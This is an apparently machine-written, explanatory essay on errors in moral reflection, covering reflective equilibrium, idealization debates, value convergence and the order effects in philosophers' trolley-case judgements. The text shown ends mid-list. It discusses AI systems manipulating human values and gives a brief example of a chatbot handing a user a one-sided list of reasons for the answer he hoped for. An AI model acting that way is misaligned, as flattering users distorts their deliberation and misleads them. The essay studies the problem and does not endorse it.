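# Errors that corrupt the process of moral reflection

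## What is an error in moral reflection, as opposed to a wrong moral view?

Moral reflection is thinking, alone or with others, that aims to improve one's moral views or values. People who reflect often still reach a wrong view, which they can usually correct by reflecting again. But sometimes the error is in how they reflect, and then reflecting again may only repeat it.

An error in moral reflection can keep a person from correcting a wrong moral view. Suppose a woman sees nothing wrong in leaving a catch of fish to suffocate on the deck of a boat, because she mistakenly believes that fish feel no pain. A friend shows her studies of how injured fish behave, and they convince her that she was wrong about the pain and then about the catch. Now suppose a man has adopted the rule that any argument against his creed proves that the person making it is corrupt. When the friend brings him a good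 argument against one of the creed's teachings, he concludes that the friend is corrupt. When someone else makes the same argument a week later, he concludes that this person is corrupt too and, if anything, holds to the creed a little more firmly.

The woman had a false belief but handled her beliefs soundly. The man has made a process error, which is a fault in how a reflector forms and revises moral views rather than in one of the views. (A reflector is the person, group, society or AI system doing the reflecting.) He would be making this error even if every article of his creed were correct, because he would cling to the creed just as firmly if it were false. Finding a process error therefore requires knowing how someone would respond to a good argument or a new fact, not just what they believe.

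The line between an error in moral reflection and a wrong moral view is not perfectly sharp. The man's rule is itself a belief, and in principle he could drop it as the woman dropped her belief about fish, but his rule also governs how he treats his other beliefs. Some versions of the rule are reasonable. It makes sense to discount a tobacco company lawyer's arguments about smoking, because the lawyer has a stake in the answer and anyone can learn about that stake without looking at the arguments. The man requires no such independent evidence and takes disagreement alone as proof of corruption. Many real cases fall between these two, and a person could move from one towards the other without noticing.

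### Reflective equilibrium

Identifying an error in moral reflection requires some account of how reflection should work. The dominant account in moral and political philosophy is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgements and general principles until they fit together.

Norman Daniels, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, traces the method to work on logic by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1955 what could justify a rule of inference. Goodman answered that a rule is justified if it agrees with the particular inferences people accept, and that people should give up a particular inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to abandon. For example, a roulette player who feels sure that black is due after a run of reds should drop the feeling once he sees that it conflicts with what he accepts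 about chance everywhere else. John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to work out principles for a just society.

Daniels illustrates the moral use of the method with the rationing of medical care. Many people start by judging that rationing by age is as unacceptable as rationing by race, on the principle that a morally irrelevant trait should not decide who gets treatment. When they consider more cases, they see that everyone ages, whereas people do not change race. A policy that treats the young and the old differently need not leave one person worse off than another if it applies to everybody over a whole life, but a policy that treats races differently will. Rationing by age then begins to look acceptable under some conditions, and the principle changes too, because it can no longer treat age and race as the same sort of trait.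 Daniels calls such a result a moral surprise.

Rawls asked people to start from considered judgements, the ones a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. He also distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which a person makes their existing opinions consistent, from a wide one, which a person reaches only after facing rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. In the wide version, everything is open to revision. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, defenders of the method mostly extend this even to the standards of justification, which they would rather settle during reflection than in advance.

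This openness means that process errors can be corrected, at least in principle, as when the roulette player corrects a habit of inference. But the method also depends on the person who uses it, because principles and theories affect the outcome only if that person finds them convincing. The man with the creed could follow every step. He could read each rival theory and conclude that it was the work of corrupt minds, and at the end his judgements and principles would fit together very well.

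Careful people also make process errors, and debates about the method contain good examples. Suppose a philosopher holds that nobody should be very badly off, and supports this with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together the theories support her conclusion. But if she believes that nobody is responsible only because she was already convinced that nobody should be very badly off, she has counted one conviction twice, and her conclusion has no new support even though her beliefs cohere. Daniels's remedy is to require that background theories rest on independent judgements.

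A more troubling example starts from Rawls's own sensible-sounding suggestion that people may discard judgements in which they have little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone with far-right commitments who is still weakly drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. If he follows the suggestion, he discards the judgements that might have helped him correct his views.

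### Metaphilosophy and the comparison with machine learning

Questions about how people ought to reflect belong to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good or bad. Philosophers pursue it partly by examining their own habits. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2024) asks how a philosopher's metaphilosophy relates to their philosophical work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, linked metaphilosophy to AI in the early 2010s and developed the connection in several posts from late 2018 onwards. The *Human-AI Safety* index page on the online forum LessWrong lists two of Dai's posts from December 2018, including *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

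That post compares human values to a machine-learning system, which learns from examples and does well on new inputs that resemble them. When the inputs are of an unfamiliar kind, which engineers call a distributional shift, the system's answers can become close to arbitrary. Such systems also fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has adjusted, often very slightly, to cause errors. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. People acquired their moral judgements in a fairly narrow range of circumstances. If they are asked whether it would be wrong to shut down a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures had evolved by accident, they will have some gut reaction, but it is unclear why anyone should trust it. Dai had once thought of human judgement as having something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison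 suggested a worse problem, that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly all around it.

Dai inferred from this that an AI system that works as its makers intended might still corrupt people's values by accident. It could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. While searching for what they like most, it could find options that affect them the way adversarial examples affect an image classifier. It could also generate wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at their request.

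The other danger is that people may deliberately use AI systems to shift other people's values for their own benefit. Attack looks easier than defence here, because an attacker only has to check whether the target's values have changed, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to do that. Cutting off all contact would prevent the manipulation, but it would also end the conversations through which people improve their morals. People who feel no need for moral development lose little by blocking outside messages, so those with simple, settled values have an advantage over those who are still unsure.

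Unlike an image classifier, a person sometimes notices that a question is strange, feels confused, and slows down, which limits the comparison between them. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) emphasizes this ability and treats philosophy as what people do when they face questions for which they have no established method. Feelings and explicit reasoning can also check each other. If a theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, revulsion is an excellent reason to distrust the theory. But feelings and reasoning can also be biased in the same direction, as when a person reasons towards a conclusion he already wants. The comparison seems strong enough to justify caution about unfamiliar questions and skilled persuaders, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary reflection fails.

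Dai's 2019 post warns of astronomical waste if wrong philosophical ideas guide a powerful AI. Another post from the same month, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, concludes that people have a smaller target to hit with AI than it appears. Some proposals would have AI systems act on idealized values, meaning the values a person would hold after some improved process of reflection. A fault in that process would directly affect what the systems do.

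In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai complained that almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy. One commenter replied that the concept is so broad that any hard problem leads to it, and that there may be no correct way of doing philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai granted that this might be so and wished more people would study the possibility. Carlsmith has since devoted an essay to the subject, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, in a series on the alignment problem. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, covers, among other questions, whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems on crucial matters about the long-run future.

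### How the process goes wrong

The faults fall roughly into five groups, though a real case will often belong to more than one.

- Bad reasoning norms are rules or habits for handling evidence and argument that lead a reflector astray. A man who takes the strength of his disgust as a measure of how wrong an act is will condemn some harmless customs and overlook cruelties that happen to be tidy.
- Value drift is a gradual change of values that the reflector did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. A lawyer who went into public defence to protect poor clients may find, after ten years of heavy caseloads, that she cares mainly about closing files.
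- Self-modification is a reflector's deliberate change to its own motives or faculties, which may damage the judgement it will later need. A soldier takes a drug that dulls guilt so that he can sleep, and afterwards guilt no longer warns him when he is about to do something terrible.
- Manipulation is an attempt by someone else to change a reflector's values by means that would work equally well whether or not the new values were better. A cult recruiter separates a newcomer from her friends and rewards her with affection for each doubt she gives up.
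- Deliberation shaped by AI is reflection in which an AI system supplies the options, the arguments or the verdicts, so that faults in the system become faults in the reflecting. A son who is wondering whether to move his father into a care home describes the problem to a chatbot in a way that shows which answer he hopes for, and the chatbot returns a list of good reasons for that answer.

### Why process errors might matter more than single mistakes

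Dai's 2019 post also offers a simple model of philosophical reasoning, which helps show how damage could spread. A reflector proposes new ideas and arguments and evaluates existing ones, and past ideas and arguments change how it does both from then on. A single wrong view is one of the items being evaluated, so the next round may remove it. An error in how the reflector proposes, evaluates or updates affects whatever views result. The woman's mistake about fish affected her opinions on trawlers, and perhaps on anglers and aquariums. The man's rule bears on everything the creed teaches about war, marriage and his children's schooling, including questions he has not yet considered.

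A process error can also keep a person from correcting his mistakes. People usually find their moral mistakes through evidence, argument and the objections of others, but the man has a reason ready for dismissing anyone who brings him these. He also cannot count on philosophy to settle the matter decisively, as a proof can in mathematics. Dai points out in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that is enough to settle every philosophical problem, and that people never really know when they have arrived at a correct answer.

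The argument for taking process errors more seriously than single mistakes is that they spread to later conclusions and can disable the means of correcting them. This is plausible, but it could be false or overstated. Some single mistakes do harm that no later correction can undo, as when a government starts a war on a false belief. Some process errors affect only one part of a person's thinking. Many gamblers, for example, reason badly about roulette but soundly about everything else. People do leave creeds with rules like the man's, so some means of correction survived in their case. The argument holds only if bad rules, drifting values and the other faults do carry over from one question to the next, and if the people who have them are less able than others to discover them.

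## By what standard can a way of reflecting be mistaken?

Calling a rule of reasoning bad, or a change of values damaging, means judging it by some standard. By his own standard, the man with the creed has a good rule, because it has protected him from one corrupt critic after another. Whether he is mistaken in some deeper sense depends partly on what values are, which philosophers have not settled.

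### If moral truths are independent of us

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a way of reflecting is good to the extent that it leads people to moral truths. By this standard the man's rule is bad even if his creed is true, because he would hold a true creed only by luck.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch compares moral reflection to a watch. Anyone who wants to know the time has a reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. In the same way, a realist has a reason to think about moral questions when rested, sober and well informed. Sobel replied to Enoch's paper in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

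Moral realism makes it clear what it would mean for reflection to go wrong, but people may still be unable to tell whether it has, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check it against. A realist can borrow habits of reasoning that have worked in mathematics and physics, where answers are easier to check, and hope that they work in ethics too.

### If values depend on the valuer

Another view is that things have value only because people care about them. On the crudest version, an act is wrong for a person if and only if that person disapproves of it. Chappell objects in *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) that this would make everyone infallible, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection pointless. It would also give no reason to prefer education to brainwashing, since both change what a person approves of, and whatever the person ended up approving of would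 be right for them.

A more careful version is what Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The attitudes might be desires, judgements or commitments. The procedure might supply missing facts, remove biases, make the person's views consistent, or let the person argue with others for a very long time.

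A realist may well agree that a fully informed person would value kindness, but would say this is because such a person would see how valuable kindness is. The idealizing subjectivist holds instead that kindness is valuable relative to a person because their idealized self would value it, and that there is no further fact about its value for the idealized self to see.

This leaves room for error. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is an unconscious robot. Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realized she had taken it up to impress a friend. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Alfred's only mistake is about a fact. Betty and Harriet need more than facts about how to get what they want, because some of their attitudes have to give way to others. Most of the examples that make idealizing subjectivism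 attractive are like theirs.

An idealizing subjectivist has difficulty telling a good procedure for reflection from brainwashing, because on this view a person's values are whatever the right procedure would produce. Drugs, surgery and brainwashing produce values too, and could in principle turn someone into a person who lives to eat bricks. A realist can say that these methods lead away from the truth about value, but a subjectivist can't, because subjectivists think there is no such truth apart from the procedure. Telling them apart would be easy if people were like an imaginary robot with the instruction to make as many paperclips as possible written in one part of its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check that the instruction was still there. A person's values are mixed up with beliefs, moods and habits of thought, so they can't be checked separately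 in this way.

Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize. If the time depended on what a watch showed, nobody would need to charge the battery to get the time right, since any reading would be correct. Subjectivists could fall back on people's actual desires, but people often want things that turn out badly for them. They could say that idealization gives more plausible answers, but then they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit answers they already believed. They could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine their options vividly before choosing. Enoch replies that people do this because they think they are finding out what is valuable. He allows that subjectivists have a better case if they openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that many of them had been doing this already.

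Sobel himself argues that, in theories of what is good for a person, idealization is justified because it gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first taste. The experimenter can do all this without knowing which flavour the person will prefer. Someone who wants a thing only because they misunderstand it does not, in an important sense, want that thing as it really is. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey has argued that subjectivism does require idealization, though not of the usual kind.

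Sobel's defence gives subjectivists an objection to some kinds of brainwashing. If a recruiter hides what life in a cult is like, the recruit's desire to join depends on a false picture of that life. But suppose a surgeon gives a man a passion for eating bricks. The man may know exactly what bricks taste like and what they do to his teeth, and still want them, so a subjectivist needs some other objection to the surgery.

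### Choosing the idealization

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by the attitudes the person actually has, or by the attitudes the person would have if idealized.

Giving the person full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Someone who knows everything cannot be missing a fact that would change their mind, and if there are no independent moral truths, they have nothing further to learn.

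But it is unclear whether anyone could take in so much and still be a good judge. Sobel himself argued in 1994 that people have to live some lives to appreciate them, and that living one life can spoil their ability to appreciate another. Someone who has had many kisses, for example, can no longer find out what the next one would have been like as a first kiss. Perhaps the idealized person could forget each life before living the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is not the same as living it, and the process might drive the person mad. On the LessWrong forum, Luke Muehlhauser and his co-author crazy88 discuss two more of Sobel's objections. The idealized person's judgement might change over time, which leaves it unclear which judgement to follow. And after experiencing perfection, the idealized person might think their ordinary self better off dead, much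 as people might think they would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people may not care about the same things as their fully informed selves. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes someone who upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how they feel, but if she has none, she may see no reason to listen to that self. Rosati also doubted that anyone could fairly compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity, because it takes a different sort of person to appreciate each, and someone who could appreciate both might have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such a person to be impossible. Rosati's arguments also don't apply if "full information" means only as much as the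 person is capable of knowing.

Several of these objections are weaker if the idealized self can make some mistakes. The writer Gwern argues this in *Against utilitarianism*, because hardly any moral theory could meet a requirement that the people applying it never err. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of a person, each with a different history, and having them vote and trade with one another. No version then has to live every life, though none can compare all of them either. They propose this as a way for an AI to estimate what someone values, and an imperfect estimate can still be useful. Idealizing subjectivism leaves less room for error, because on that view the procedure's outcome makes things valuable.

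Carlsmith has a different worry, that he might not recognize his fully informed self at all. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrored machines and intricate patterns of light, which together compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and perhaps a bit like abstract jazz, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe says this would be a ridiculous mistake, and Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same changes. Yet few people deciding whether to put down a sick dog would ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy, and it is similarly hard to see why what Carlsmith would think after those changes should settle what he ought to do now.

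Full information also leaves a great deal open. The outcome may be path dependent, varying with the order or circumstances of the steps, so that reading one novel before another produces a different galaxy Joe. Each galaxy Joe must also decide how to reconcile his conflicting desires and how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with strong intuitions, and more facts won't settle either question. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, but if ethics has no independent truth to find, it is unclear why simplicity should count there. Adding calmness or empathy to the procedure only raises the question of why those qualities matter, as when Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?"

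Perhaps a person's actual attitudes determine the right way for them to reflect. If someone trusts their own judgement most when calm, calm reflection would be the right procedure for them. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and their choice of method might depend on things as trivial as breakfast or the weather. It is also unclear why attitudes about reflection should overrule all the others. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and also wants not to want this, but both are her desires.

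A more serious problem is that this answer makes people infallible about procedures. The man with the creed sincerely endorses his rule. If his endorsement makes the rule right for him, he reflects perfectly every time he decides that a critic is corrupt. Some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them, and they too would be beyond criticism. A natural objection is that they wouldn't choose this if they understood it better.

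That protest relies on the attitudes people would have if idealized, and it is circular unless someone can say how to idealize people. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring the idealized person to endorse the procedure doesn't help much, because a skilled brainwasher can leave the victim grateful. He also tries adding checks, such as having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take no step of reasoning until another ten copies have spent a thousand years considering and approving it. But a hundred copies or a billion years might catch another mistake, so any stopping point looks arbitrary.

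Carlsmith concludes that people can't discover all their values by working out what some better version of themselves would want. At some point they have to choose which versions to trust, and in choosing they partly create their values. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. This view is attractive, but it makes some process errors harder to describe. If a person's choice creates the standard, it is unclear what standard could make that choice a mistake, even if a manipulator influenced it.

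### Coherent people with terrible values

Even if subjectivists could agree on a procedure, it might endorse values that seem absurd or terrible. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thought him plainly irrational. Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that such a man need not be mistaken if his values are perfectly coherent. He is one of her "ideally coherent eccentrics", as is a coherent Caligula who wants above all to torture people. On Street's view, what matters to someone depends on the values they happen to start with.

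Street argues in part that such people would be much stranger than they first sound. Chappell, who disagrees with her, sets out one of her points in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Suppose the man's indifference vanishes when Tuesday begins, and he then regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, and the earlier one may have to scheme to make sure the later one suffers. Readers who find him irrational may be reacting to this conflict, so he is a less clear counterexample than he seems. Caligula is harder to explain away, because his desires need not conflict.

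### Would good reflection lead people to the same place?

The choice of procedure would matter less if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against expecting this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power in the future would come to accept the correct moral view and act on it.

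MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will keep agreeing as much as they do now. Almost everyone values health and wealth, partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. As technology improves, people will be able to pursue their ultimate goals more directly, and those goals may then diverge. A life designed to maximize pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which would disappoint someone who thinks that a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president received a revelation that it should do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

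MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They picture reflection as a partly random walk through a space of moral views. Two people who leave the same spot will still be near each other after walking 10 metres in any direction, but over 100 miles a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. In the same way, people whose moral views are close now could move far apart as they reflect more. Future people might spread out even further, because they could alter their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different training.

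Past moral progress may be only weak evidence that something draws people's moral views together. Slavery has become unacceptable almost everywhere, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, but people with modern values will naturally approve of a trend towards modern values. The trend might have been different if China had had the industrial revolution or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Many past reforms also depended on the victims speaking up for themselves, which animals such as chickens can't do.

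Their main argument concerns what they call free parameters, questions that facts and logic leave open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Other people will have to decide whether anything besides welfare matters and, if so, how to trade it off against happiness. If they think extra amounts of some good matter less and less, they need to agree on the exact mathematical form of the decline. The idealizing procedure also has free parameters. People differ in how much they care about consistency, how they weigh intuitions against simplicity, which arguments persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

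MacAskill and Moorhouse treat realism and antirealism separately. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, because there is something to discover. But the moral truth might well seem alien to them, and they might not act on it. If moral beliefs always bring some motivation, people may avoid learning truths that would require great sacrifices. If moral beliefs can come without motivation, people may accept the truth without changing their behavior, just as many already admit that they should give more to charity but don't.

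Antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of us. If antirealism is right, what people morally ought to do may be closer to what they already want, but there is less reason to expect different people to eventually agree. If there were an objectively correct way to idealize everyone's values, the idealized values might converge. But much of the reason for being a subjectivist is suspicion of objective correctness in ethics, and anyone who believes in such a method has given up that suspicion.

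### What would make convergence likely

The picture of the two walkers shows less than it seems to, because the distance between them depends heavily on whether anything pulls them back towards a common point. If each takes random steps of the same average size, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 141 step lengths after 10,000 steps. If each walker also moves 1 per cent of the way towards a common point before each step, the typical distance levels off at about 10 step lengths. Even a weak pull makes a large difference over a long period of reflection, so the argument against convergence has to rest on the free parameters and not on the picture.

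Correcting factual mistakes would bring people's moral views somewhat closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that much moral disagreement may come from such mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would recognize once they were pointed out, and that advanced AI could help remove both. A moral truth that people could perceive would bring their views closer still. Without one, the best hope for agreement is probably that human beings have enough in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that shared human preferences are far too weak to lead two people to the same option among an astronomically large number.

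They need such exact agreement because they believe only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value people could achieve. Identifying a bad way of reflecting requires much less agreement. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealized selves might disagree about a lot, but that hardly any of them would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats. If a process leads someone to a value that nearly all the plausible alternatives would lead them to reject, that is a reason to suspect the process. Some cases will be less clear. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers how to combine the rankings of idealized advisers who still disagree, and any answer requires another choice of procedure.

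Agreement would not prove that reflection had gone well, either. People who reflect together copy one another, so a mistake can spread as easily as an insight. Agreement between people who had different starting points and methods and no contact with one another would be stronger evidence, but such cases are rare, because societies trade with, conquer and imitate one another. Even agreement without contact could mislead. Carlsmith imagines an idea so potent that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, yet is in some sense wrong.

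### Errors that everyone can recognize, and errors that only a realist can

Realists and idealizing subjectivists can agree about many process errors. Both can object to a way of reflecting that leaves people with false beliefs about things they care about. Alfred cares about his puppy's happiness, so a habit of mind that keeps him from discovering that the puppy is a robot is bad for him on either view. Both can also object to faulty inferences, such as counting one conviction twice. And both can fault the man with the creed, even if he endorses his rule, because whether a critic is corrupt is a question of fact.

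They can also both object to a process that the person would reject both before and after going through it. Suppose a woman declares, before a long interrogation, that nothing she comes to believe from exhaustion should count. She does form new beliefs from exhaustion, but after a few nights' sleep she still thinks they shouldn't count.

This won't detect successful brainwashing, because the victim approves of it afterwards. An objection beforehand isn't enough to show that something is brainwashing either, since a boy may dread going to school and later be glad he went. A subjectivist can usually still tell brainwashing from education by looking at how each works. Good teachers give their pupils true beliefs and show them how to check what they hear, whereas brainwashers generally lie and keep their victims away from anyone who might contradict them. But someone might one day be able to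 change a person's values without deceiving them or damaging their reasoning. If the person objected beforehand and was content afterwards, a subjectivist would have to decide which attitude counts, and none of the three ways of choosing an idealization gives a settled answer.

Only a realist can find an error in a process that is well informed, consistent and acceptable to the person throughout. Suppose a man reflects carefully for years, with every relevant fact in front of him, and ends up caring nothing about the suffering of strangers. He approved of this way of thinking at the start and still does. Some Kantians would deny that he could be fully consistent, because they think that valuing anything commits him to valuing other people. If he is consistent, Street would have to accept that he has made no mistake, though she could still detest his values and try to stop him from acting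 on them. A realist can say that his reflection has failed, because the suffering of strangers matters whether or not he cares about it. She can say the same of a whole society that came to share his view. But she is relying on her own moral judgement, and the man would say that her reflection has gone wrong, not his.

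## How do bad rules and habits of reasoning mislead careful people?

Most errors in moral reflection are ordinary ones that both realists and subjectivists would want to avoid. For example, a person's view of killing often depends on which of two stories they read first, even if they are a professor of ethics, and neither side thinks it should.

### Bad starting points

Reflective equilibrium has to begin with judgements people already hold. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that someone could make every adjustment faultlessly and still reach an unreasonable view, because he began with unreasonable judgements. They imagine a person who believes people have a moral duty to kill at random now and then. He may be calm and confident and have nothing to gain, so his belief could pass Rawls's test for a considered judgement. If he keeps it and changes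 whatever conflicts with it, he could end up with coherent beliefs that include a duty to kill at random.

Kelly and McGrath compare the random killer with someone who begins studying fruit flies with baseless beliefs about them. The researcher will have to give up those beliefs if he uses the best scientific methods, but reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the killer will have to give up his. They conclude that the interesting question is what makes some starting judgements more reasonable than others, and that searching for equilibrium won't answer it.

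Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, reply that the random killer must do much more than make his beliefs consistent. He also needs principles that cover a wide range of cases, support from background theories, and answers to the people he regards as his equals or as experts. There are many arguments against random killing, such as those from human rights or the Golden Rule, and it is hard to think of one good argument for it. If his belief survived all this, he could explain why it had only seemed absurd. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that it would then be reasonable for him to hold it, though other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that. Scientific procedure may not guarantee reasonable results either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who could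 appear to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings.

This is a good answer about random killing, because almost everything else that people believe counts against it. But Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit that their answer relies on an assumption about which moral beliefs people actually have, and the assumption helps less when a whole society shares a bad judgement. A slave owner in ancient Athens could find support for slavery in common opinions about nature and the household, and many people he looked up to owned slaves. His slaves might have corrected him, but he didn't regard them as his equals. The man with the creed escapes correction in a similar way, because he stops regarding people as equals once they criticize it.

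Kelly and McGrath's argument suggests admitting only starting judgements that already have something in their favour. But whoever decides which to admit has to rely on other judgements, which may themselves be faulty. Strict entry requirements can also exclude judgements that people need. Someone who suffers discrimination has a personal interest in the judgement "I am being treated unfairly here", so on a strict reading of Rawls's test she would have to set it aside. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would admit all such judgements and use reflection to separate the sound ones from the faulty ones.

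### Order and framing

Even people with sensible starting judgements may apply them inconsistently. Philosophers often test principles against imaginary cases, and experiments have found that people's reactions to such cases vary with irrelevant details. Until the early 2010s, nearly all the participants in these experiments were lay people, and some philosophers responded that trained philosophers might do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this response the expertise defence.

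In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgments, partly with two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading towards five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Most people think it is wrong to push the man, and many think it is fine to divert the boxcar. But people who read Push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. The order effects were about the same size among professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

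In their next experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers a good chance to do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

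Participants rated the diversion 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, when they read Switch first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when they read it second. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, 24 per cent of participants rated Switch and Push the same when they read Switch first, compared with 45 per cent when they read it second. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent.

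The same participants also chose between programmes for dealing with a disaster. In one case, a disease was about to kill 800 people. The safe programme would save 200, while the risky one had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die, although the programmes were the same. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the risky programme when they read about people being saved, and 79 per cent when they read about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

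Participants told to reflect spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, called themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion did no better than the rest. When Switch came second, the share who rated the two boxcar cases the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent among specialists in ethics and from 42 to 52 per cent among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Philosophers are not poor reasoners in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were unusually good at evaluating arguments.

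Perhaps some of these shifts were reasonable. David Mandel has suggested that people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme a better bet under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second disaster case as in the first. Instead, participants' second choices moved towards what people chose under the opposite wording, as if the first case were still influencing them. Reading Push may also teach people something relevant to Switch, but it is hard to see what a philosopher who has taught both cases for years would learn from it.

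A better objection is that spending a minute or two on a questionnaire is very different from writing a book. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results and are still inclined to think that order and wording have little effect on people with enough expertise, but they couldn't find that level of expertise in their sample.

Philosophers who already knew about framing were just as susceptible to it as those who didn't, so knowing about an effect is not enough to correct for it. Defenders of reflective equilibrium say that people can learn about these effects and allow for them, but to do so people would have to change how they work, for example by asking colleagues who had read the cases in a different order for their judgments.

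### How order can change where a person ends up

A one-point shift on a questionnaire probably fades by the next day, but it could last much longer if people turn each judgement into a principle and then refuse to reconsider it. Rawls accepted that the course a person's reflection takes may affect the principles they settle on.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each hear three arguments about killing.

- Diversion: five deaths are worse than one, so it is right to divert a danger from five people towards one.
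- Use: a person is not a tool, so it is wrong to use someone's body to save others, even five others.
- Equivalence: the victim is just as dead either way, so if the numbers are the same, it makes no moral difference how someone is killed.

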